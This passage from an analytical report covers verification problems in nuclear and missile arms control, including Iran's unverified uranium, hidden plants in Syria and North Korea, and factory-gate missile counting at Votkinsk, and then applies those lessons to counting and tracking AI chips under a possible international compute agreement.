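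The most worrying part is the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% or so that weapons designers prefer. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this stock, so they know fairly well how much there was, but not whether bombing buried or destroyed some of it or whether Iran has moved it since they last saw it.

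Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify this kind of material every month. By mid-November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. The agency had turned to commercial satellite images, which showed activity at Natanz and Fordow and regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. But it could not confirm the nature or purpose of any of this without going to the sites. The vehicles at Isfahan, for example, could have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or bringing in cement.

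Inspectors entered most of the undamaged sites at least once before the end of February 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped a second time. When inspections resumed in June, Iran opened only the Bushehr nuclear power station, where the IAEA worked from 1 to 3 June. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) called the result a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring".

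One of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is, for practical purposes, as hidden as an undeclared one. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the June 2025 attacks. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day and they never went. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency as saying that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

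Diplomacy did not reopen the sites. In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that would have had Iran dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of the IAEA's 13 November report, describes both events. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.

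In the November report Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* puts the missing stock at 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium. These figures match the IAEA's June table if the 834.4 kilograms in other chemical forms are left out. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September and October but had seen none of the bombed plants. (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) counts a single IAEA visit to Iran since June 2025, which the agency's own reports contradict.)

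None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near Isfahan. Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb the same sites again, and it accuses its attackers of hiding behind the inspectors' legal authority. Its argument has some basis, since both attacks followed critical IAEA findings. But while Iran refuses normal inspections, other countries cannot tell whether it is afraid of attack or building a bomb. The United States has offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, which suggests it does not expect satellites alone to answer the question.

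### North Korea's centrifuge halls

North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and later built an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear complex. From 2002, American officials accused it of having a secret centrifuge programme. According to Wood and colleagues, the only public evidence as late as July 2008 was reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, and no plant was publicly known.

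North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors from Yongbyon in April 2009. In November 2010 it invited a small group from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and showed them a modern hall containing what their hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had known the building as a workshop for reactor fuel. Its new blue roof was visible in satellite images, but nobody had publicly identified the centrifuge plant under it.

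The hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built and installed so many machines in about 19 months without first running centrifuges somewhere else. If he was right, there was another centrifuge plant that the visitors had not been shown. The visitors could not take measurements, so they could not confirm that the machines they saw were enriching uranium.

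Many analysts believe a large building at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang, is an undeclared enrichment plant. Panda, the co-author of *Trust, but P(verify)*, published its location in 2018 after working with researchers who had studied satellite images. American intelligence had reportedly watched the building for years. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, disagreed in 2020. He thought the site lacked features an enrichment plant needs and was more likely a workshop making centrifuge parts.

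In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges, without saying where they were taken. Analysts compared the hall with the outline of the Kangson building and found a good fit, and in 2025 Grossi spoke of undeclared enrichment facilities at both Kangson and Yongbyon. The evidence has moved towards Panda's view since Heinonen wrote. But no inspector has been inside the Kangson building, and North Korea could have left things out of the photographs it published.

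### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria hid a reactor that had not yet started running, so it did not give off the heat that ought to make a running reactor easier to find than a centrifuge plant. According to American intelligence, Syria began building it around 2001 at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help and a design much like that of the reactor at Yongbyon.

An analyst who knew Yongbyon might have recognised the building's outline, so the Syrians added false outer walls and a false roof that made it look like a plain box. Buried pipes brought cooling water from the river, so the site needed no cooling tower. As at Tarmiya, the site had no obvious air defences.

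American analysts learned around 2005 that Syrians and North Koreans were working together in the region. They searched satellite images and found the building but could not tell what it was. In the spring of 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building during construction, which showed the steel lining and the top of a reactor. Without these photographs, analysts might not have identified the building until Syria switched the reactor on.

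Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria on 6 September 2007. Within weeks Syria had cleared the wreckage, covered the site with earth and started a new building on top. The United States made its evidence public in April 2008, and that June Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium of a type Syria had not declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria refused further visits to the places the agency wanted to see. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

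In 2024 IAEA inspectors took samples at three other places they suspected of links to Al Kibar and found uranium particles at one of them, some 17 years after the bombing. The inquiry continued after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. The *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), welcomed new contacts between Syria and the IAEA and called for clarity about the old regime's nuclear work.

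### Only the plants that somebody found

The dates for these sites are uneven. Some rest on the builder's own account, and governments rarely publish when they first became suspicious.

| Site | Work began | First known suspicion | Public exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | Mid-1990s | August 2002 | 2003 | Exiles named the company; particles proved uranium work |
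| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | Late 2001 | August 2002 | Satellite images and purchase data, then exiles |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | About 2005 | September 2007 to April 2008 | Photographs from inside |
| Kangson, North Korea (disputed) | About 2002 | Unclear | 2018 | American intelligence and private analysts |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006, or 2007 by Iran's account | Some years before 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence |
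| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | None known for this building | November 2010 | North Korea itself |

The time from first work to public exposure ranges from about a year at Natanz to about 16 years at Kangson. Routine inspections exposed none of the six plants, although inspectors did establish what Iran had done at Kalaye. The delays average about six years, but that figure may not be a reliable guide to how long a hidden plant stays secret.

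That conclusion would be too optimistic, because the table can't include plants that nobody has found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states start 100 hidden plants in the same year and each has a 10% chance of discovery every year. The plants would stay hidden for 10 years on average. But after the first 10 years, only about 65 would have been discovered, after an average of about 4.6 years. Somebody who studied only those known cases would underestimate how long plants stay hidden by more than half.

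The real bias is probably worse, because some plants are easier to find than others. Natanz was enormous, and foreign analysts suspected it almost as soon as construction began. A workshop the size of Kalaye, run by a government that bought little abroad and had no exiles disclosing its secrets, would have been far less likely to appear in the table.

A list of discovered plants also leaves out the false alarms. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, and with a large delivery of food aid expected, North Korea let an American team visit the site in May 1999. The team found a large set of unfinished, empty tunnels.

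## Mobile missiles and inspection at the factory gate

Arms control has also had to deal with weapons that states are allowed to hide. A nuclear missile on a lorry is safer from surprise attack if the enemy does not know where it is, and a country that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to fire first in a crisis. But a treaty that limits missiles works only if each side can check how many the other has. The United States and the Soviet Union settled on factory-gate counting, which means verifying missiles where they are made instead of searching for them after they disperse.

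### One missile among 23 shelters

By the late 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their underground silos. In 1979 the Carter administration decided to protect the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads, by moving it around. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the design. The Air Force would spread 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own large transporter and a cluster of 23 shelters about a mile apart. The transporter would visit every shelter, leaving the missile in one and a decoy in each of the other 22.

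OTA assumed that an attacking warhead had an 85% chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. On that assumption, 3,000 warheads, roughly the threat the Air Force had planned for, would destroy 2,550 shelters and about 111 missiles. An attacker who knew where the missiles were could destroy 170 of them with 200 warheads.

The scheme therefore depended on the decoys. OTA listed ten kinds of physical signature that could reveal a missile, including heat, noise, chemical vapours, radiation from the warheads and the slight tilt of the ground under the missile's weight. The decoy was a concrete arch that matched the missile and its launcher in weight (500,000 pounds), centre of gravity and magnetic field. Crews would have to do the same things for the same length of time at every shelter. Even so, a sensor buried halfway along a cluster's road could reveal which half held the missile if it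 could distinguish a transporter carrying the missile from one carrying a decoy.

OTA would not predict whether the concealment would work until it had been tested at full scale. One overlooked signature could expose the whole force, and the United States might never find out. The number of shelters also had to keep ahead of the number of Soviet warheads. OTA thought the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available to attack the shelters by 1990, in which case the Air Force would need about 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles for 100 missiles to survive. That would raise the cost of building the system and running it for ten years from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion.

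### Verifying the total without the positions

The shelters made it harder for the Soviet Union to check the number of missiles. SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, required each side to let the other verify its forces by national technical means. OTA's chapter *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* reports that the treaty also banned long-range missiles on surface ships, because negotiators could find no way to make the ships countable without also making them easy to destroy.

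For the MX, the Air Force planned to let Soviet satellites count the missiles before they entered the shelters. Workers would assemble the missiles slowly, in the open, in a single area. One specially built road would lead from there to the clusters of shelters, and the loaded transporters would be too big and heavy to use any other. Once a missile was inside its cluster, an earth barrier would close the entrance, and nobody could remove the barrier without leaving marks visible from space. If Soviet analysts saw one missile and nothing else enter each cluster, they would know the total without knowing which shelter held each missile.

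The plan also allowed for later checks. Each shelter roof had two concrete plugs under five feet of earth. First, the transporter would take the missile to the cluster's maintenance building and leave decoys in all 23 shelters. Crews would then uncover and remove the plugs, and satellites would have two days to look through matching gaps in the decoys and confirm that no shelter held a missile. Because the missile's position would be obvious during those two days, the Air Force could hardly have opened every cluster at once.

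The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, argued in *The MX Weapon System* (1981) that the plugs were unnecessary because controlled assembly and entry should already prevent anyone from adding missiles undetected. It estimated that the plugs, barriers and other extra features would cost about $1 billion. GAO's argument holds only if satellites never miss a delivery, and the plugs would have provided a second chance to catch one they missed. OTA suggested that such extras could also be useful in bargaining. The United States wanted any future Soviet mobile missile to be just as easy to count, and its negotiators might have to ask for some procedures they did not need in order to get the ones they did.

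OTA was more worried about what the Soviet Union might do with a shelter system of its own. With roads, crews and thousands of spare shelters ready, it could quickly deploy missiles stockpiled elsewhere if it abandoned a treaty, or add them secretly while the treaty was in force. Moscow objected that every shelter in the American plan counted as a fixed launcher, and SALT II banned new fixed launchers.

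President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, and the Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos. The plan to count missiles as they left assembly was therefore never used, but a 1987 treaty included a stricter version of it.

### The gate at Votkinsk

In 1977, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned the SS-20 and all other ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both sides had three years to destroy their existing missiles.

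The treaty did not ban the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union was still making. Its first stage was much like the SS-20's, and both missiles left the same plant, at Votkinsk near the Urals, in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history of the inspections, reports that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and that the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Satellites could not measure that 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

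American inspectors therefore moved to Votkinsk. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988, and the treaty allowed up to 30 to watch the plant around the clock for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. When a railway wagon large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile left the plant, they could weigh and measure it, and use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Soviet negotiators had proposed these instruments.

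The inspectors could also pick eight missiles a year and have their canisters opened. A simple calculation suggests that eight openings are likely to expose large-scale cheating. Suppose 40 canisters leave the plant in a year (an invented figure). If one of them holds a banned missile, eight random openings have a 20% chance of finding it. With five banned missiles, the chance of finding at least one is 69%, and with ten it is 92%. A single banned missile would probably get through, but it would make little military difference.

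The openings mattered most in the early years, because CargoScan, the X-ray machine meant to scan every wagon, took a long time to install. In March 1990 a missile left the plant while the two sides were disputing whether the machine was ready. Lifflander (2015) recalls this "Votkinsk missile crisis" in The Moscow Times as a rare low point in the treaty's history. Secretary of State James Baker intervened personally, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet made about the treaty. The dispute was narrow, but the inspectors could not easily make up for a missed scan, because the missile was on its way to join a mobile unit.

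Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so this post existed mainly for reciprocity. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, after the full 13 years, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

### Road-mobile missiles under START I

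START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited long-range missiles without banning them. Inspectors at a gate could count new SS-25s, but the United States also needed to know that the missiles already in the field stayed within the limits. From 1994 to 2009 the treaty combined several rules for this purpose:

- **Confined areas.** Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. They could leave to train, to relocate or to disperse.
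- **Notifications.** Each side had to tell the other when it relocated launchers or dispersed them for an exercise.
- **Unique identifiers.** Every missile for a mobile launcher carried its own production number, which inspectors could check against the owner's declarations.
- **Display on request.** Up to seven times a year, either side could name restricted areas at one of the other's bases. The other side then had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and put the launchers where satellites could see them.

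The displays served the same purpose as the MX roof plugs but required no digging. A single request could cover no more than a tenth of a country's road-mobile launchers, so neither side had to expose its whole force at once.

Monitoring at the Votkinsk gate continued under START I. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment that inspectors could install, including television cameras. The treaty also limited each side to 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, because a launcher that has fired can be loaded again.

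The identifiers made the other checks much more powerful. An inspector who saw eight missiles at a base could check each one's number against the declarations instead of only counting them. One missile with an undeclared number would be evidence of cheating, even if the total was allowed. A state with undeclared missiles would have to keep them away from every inspected base, as well as from the crews and workshops there.

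### When counting at the factory works

With factory-gate counting, inspectors watch a few exits instead of searching a whole country. This works only if production is concentrated in a few known places, the items are distinctive enough to recognise as they leave, and inspectors know how many already existed when monitoring began.

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 because, it said, Russia had built and deployed a banned cruise missile. That missile came from a different manufacturer, so inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen it even if they had still been there. A country would find it harder to hide production of long-range ballistic missiles at a second plant, because it would need engines, fuel and probably test flights, which other countries can look for.

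Votkinsk shows that inspectors can identify items that are not very distinctive. A difference of 20 centimetres was enough there, because the inspectors had the right instrument and every large wagon had to stop. It also helped that missiles are too large for a person to carry out hidden.

The existing stock is the hardest to deal with, because watching the gate more carefully cannot correct a mistake about it. Inspectors calculate today's total as the starting stock, plus what has come out of the factory, minus what they have seen destroyed, so any error in the starting figure stays in the total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state declares 500 missiles but has 550. After ten years of perfect monitoring, the count will still be 50 too low. If a later treaty cuts the limit to 100, those 50 missiles will equal half the declared force instead of a tenth. OTA noted more generally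 that the lower the limit, the fewer hidden missiles it takes to matter strategically.

This happened on a small scale under the INF Treaty. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, shorter-range missiles that the treaty banned and that Votkinsk had also assembled. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet Union had not declared these missiles, and said it had handed them over before the treaty was signed. They had left the factory before the first American inspector arrived, and became known only because the countries that held them disclosed them.

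Inspectors can narrow such a gap by studying old production records, looking for breaks in serial numbers and interviewing workers. The problem also shrinks with time, because missiles age and a state cannot test-fire hidden ones without attracting attention. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit, because after the deadline for destruction a single sighting proves a violation. None of this gives an exact starting figure. Any plan to count AI chips faces the same difficulty, because manufacturers have already sold millions of them without monitoring.

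### No treaty and no inspections

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It kept the unique identifiers but replaced permanent monitoring at Votkinsk with a requirement that Russia give notice before a missile left the plant. The treaty did not count warheads in storage, which either side could add to its missiles fairly quickly (TASS, *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, 2026).

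On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges that year, although both countries said they were keeping to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding missiles from them.

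In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The six months passed without a successor treaty. The Trump administration wants a treaty that includes China, which refuses to take part. On 5 August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source who said there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

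Satellites can still photograph bases and the outside of factories. But Russia has been building mobile missiles for more than three years without telling Washington when they leave the plant, and each new missile makes it less certain how many Russia would have at the start of any new treaty.

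## Counting AI chips to find what is missing

An agreement to limit AI computing would, like a new missile treaty, start with a large existing stock that no inspector has counted. Most proposals for such agreements still rely on counting. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, most include a register of where AI chips are, and the rest would track chip production. The figures available today come from company accounts, customs records, court cases and the press.

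*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three reasons to track chips instead of searching for buildings. One is that a government that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of about 5,000. If distributed training (training one model on chips at several linked sites) keeps improving, 20 such clusters could do the work of a single site with 100,000 chips. A state could afford this even if it cost 30% more.

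Another reason to count chips is that most data centers have little to do with AI, which used less than a fifth of their electricity when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Inspectors going from building to building would waste most of their visits, and would have to ask for access to sites that run classified government networks. Finally, AI chips come from very few factories. Scher and Thiergart would also look for data centers, and think the search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

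### From the factory to the data center

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could monitor the whole supply chain, and that governments could halt production if monitoring failed. They also think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is not feasible for now, because it would have to be so large and complex.

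Inspectors could count chips at the factory gate, as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. But a single lorry can carry a great many chips, whereas a missile needs a railway wagon, so inspectors would have to track the chips to the data center. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that needs no new technology. Each country lists its AI data centers and the chips in them, and owners report every sale or move to a central register. Inspectors then visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Between visits, cameras and monitored exits guard against removals.

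Inspectors can save a lot of work by checking a random sample of registered chips instead of all of them. If 100 of a site's 10,000 registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten are missing, the chance is about 26%. Sampling cannot detect chips that were never registered, because the sample is drawn from the register.

Servers in known places could also help to prove where chips are by sending each one a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, five each way, is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable from the server. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method only narrows a chip's location to a region, but that might be enough to show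 that a chip exported to Malaysia is no longer there.

The timing proves nothing unless the right chip sent the reply. Each chip would sign its replies with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could use another device to reply from the approved place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from the most capable states. In late 2024 they expected better-protected chips to take at least two years. A quicker option would be to seal existing chips in tamper-proof cases with a small secure processor. They thought this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

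Location checks also need an internet connection. If a chip stops responding, its owner may have moved it, unplugged it or worn it out, so someone still has to check in person.

### The balance, and its unit

The fullest public account of the world's AI chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from a research group that studies trends in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cited its figures in July 2026:

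| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. The Chinese entry makes sense only in H100-equivalents. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Chinese customers have legally bought nearly 2 million foreign AI chips, and Huawei has supplied another 1.25 million. Together these 3.2 million chips come to only 1.16 million H100-equivalents, because many are slow. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, counts for about 0.15 of an H100.

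Inspectors would have to track both the number of chips and their combined speed, because serial numbers identify individual chips while a limit on computing would probably apply to the combined speed. A gap of 200,000 H100-equivalents could be about 630,000 of Nvidia's older A100s or about 80,000 of its newer B200s.

That gap is only 1% of the 20.2 million, but it is nearly as much computing as Stargate Abilene in Texas had in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the site, Oracle's largest data center project that year, had 250,000 H100-equivalents in place by then. A balance that is 99% accurate could therefore miss one of the world's bigger AI data centers.

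Today's estimates are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and chip prices, without serial numbers. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips (*AI Chip Sales*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the chips Google designs for itself, which is seven times as wide as a 1% error in the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had forgotten to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the total by about 1 million, or 5%. Inspectors with the manufacturers' shipping records should do far better, but they could make the same kind of mistake.

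The 20.2 million figure covers sales up to the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it reached roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026, and 1% of it would be 400,000.

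### Untraced chips are not hidden chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their declarations alone would cover most of the stock. The 3.36 million in the "other" row belong to many more owners, which Epoch AI says include smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own AI models, and scientific laboratories. Most of these owners are missing from the traced total because less information is available about them, and nothing suggests that they are hiding.

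Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is probably too high, because the missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place. But it could be too low, because knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. A company with a clean record of purchases could still have passed some of its chips on.

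Delays can also make chips appear to be missing when no one has hidden them. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until months later. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. If chips took one quarter to start running, an inspector who compared sales with working chips would therefore find a shortfall of about 4 million H100-equivalents.

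Published accounts can close some of these gaps. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, has reported how many chips it runs and how much power its data centers can supply. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, those chips should have brought in about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion. A listed company would find it hard to lose a large number of chips without making such figures inconsistent, but a state agency publishes no comparable accounts to check.

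### Chips that reached China anyway

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the closest thing so far to a trial of chip tracking, though they lack the registers and inspectors of a real verification regime. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025.

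| Calculation | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first calculation starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may not have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The estimate is eight times larger at the low end of that range than at the high end. The 25% figure relies on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

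The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

Other estimates are of a similar size. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed its method for the second calculation. As with the reports of Iraqi mobile laboratories, the three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

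Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia chips through another company. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and implies that much of the rest did too. When this case became public, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The courts have yet to test most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list.

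The other case is a simple material balance, comparing chips imported with chips found on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted servers with the equivalent of only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. That leaves some 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, that nobody has publicly located. They may be in China, in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership is opaque and may have links to China. It also warned that its tally of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, since it covered only six months of government records.

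Customs records support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for ordinary reasons, such as how they classify goods that pass through a third country, but this gap is large. Fortune (2025) reported in March that American officials, already worried about the route, had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received.

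A treaty could work better than this, because its members would share their records and receiving an unregistered chip would itself be a violation. Currently, selling a smuggled chip inside China breaks no Chinese law. But the smugglers so far have mostly been traders and middlemen, and a government set on hiding chips would have more money and could give its buyers official cover.

### How much computing power China has

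The answer depends on what one counts. ChinaTalk divides China's supply into four parts, all in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users can rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
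| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer also arrived at about 2.8 million, starting from what it takes to train Chinese AI models and run them for daily use. The two writers compared results only afterwards. ChinaTalk still claims only that its estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten.

The chips in the last category are in other countries, so inspectors in China could not find them. Excluding them leaves about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's figures for official purchases and smuggling add up to almost the same number, though with more smuggled chips and fewer Chinese ones. China's share of the world's AI computing power is just over 5% counting only official purchases, about 10% using customs and production data to trace where chips end up, and more than 12.5% including rented chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters,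 treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because much of the country's computing is opaque.

Outsiders have particular trouble counting chips that China makes itself. These never cross a border, so they leave no customs record, and no American company reports the revenue. Huawei is the largest producer, but at least nine other companies have sold AI chips, adding about 200,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI's ownership data omits these because Huawei is the only Chinese manufacturer it covers. The omitted chips alone equal 1% of the world total.

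Inspectors could count every Chinese chip correctly and still misjudge the total computing power, because it is unclear whether the chips perform as their makers claim. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But an agreement would still need inspectors at Chinese factories, because tracking at TSMC would not cover chips made entirely in China.

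### Chips sold before an agreement

If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and they would have to search for it only once, when the agreement began. That search would be hard, as Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the chips already sold. Technicians can add new security hardware only to chips already found, so inspectors would depend on declarations, sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers to find the older stock.

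AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, so about 60% of it dates from the last 12 months and 84% from the last two years. This helps with counting chips, because most of the sales records are recent and most of the buyers are still in business. But fast growth also makes delay more damaging, since the unmonitored stock roughly doubles every nine months until tracking starts.

Chips also wear out. If a state kept back 200,000 H100-equivalents and 10% failed each year (an invented rate), it would have about 118,000 left after five years. The real rate would depend partly on how badly the owner needs the chips. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its oldest chips in 2023 but will retire none in 2026, because customers still want them. A secret programme that could not buy replacements would have even more reason to keep old chips running, but would have to do so without Nvidia's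 technicians.

Inspectors would need to see worn-out chips destroyed. Otherwise a state could explain any shortfall by saying that it had scrapped the missing chips, and nobody could check. Iraq destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and inspectors were never able to account for all of them.

Better training methods would offset the loss of chips to attrition. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. In the example above, the state would have 180,000 H100-equivalents left after one year, but they could train a model that would have needed 540,000 at the start. Unless the agreement also slowed research into training methods, the hidden stock would become more useful each year even as it shrank.

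## Finding data centers by images, heat and power use

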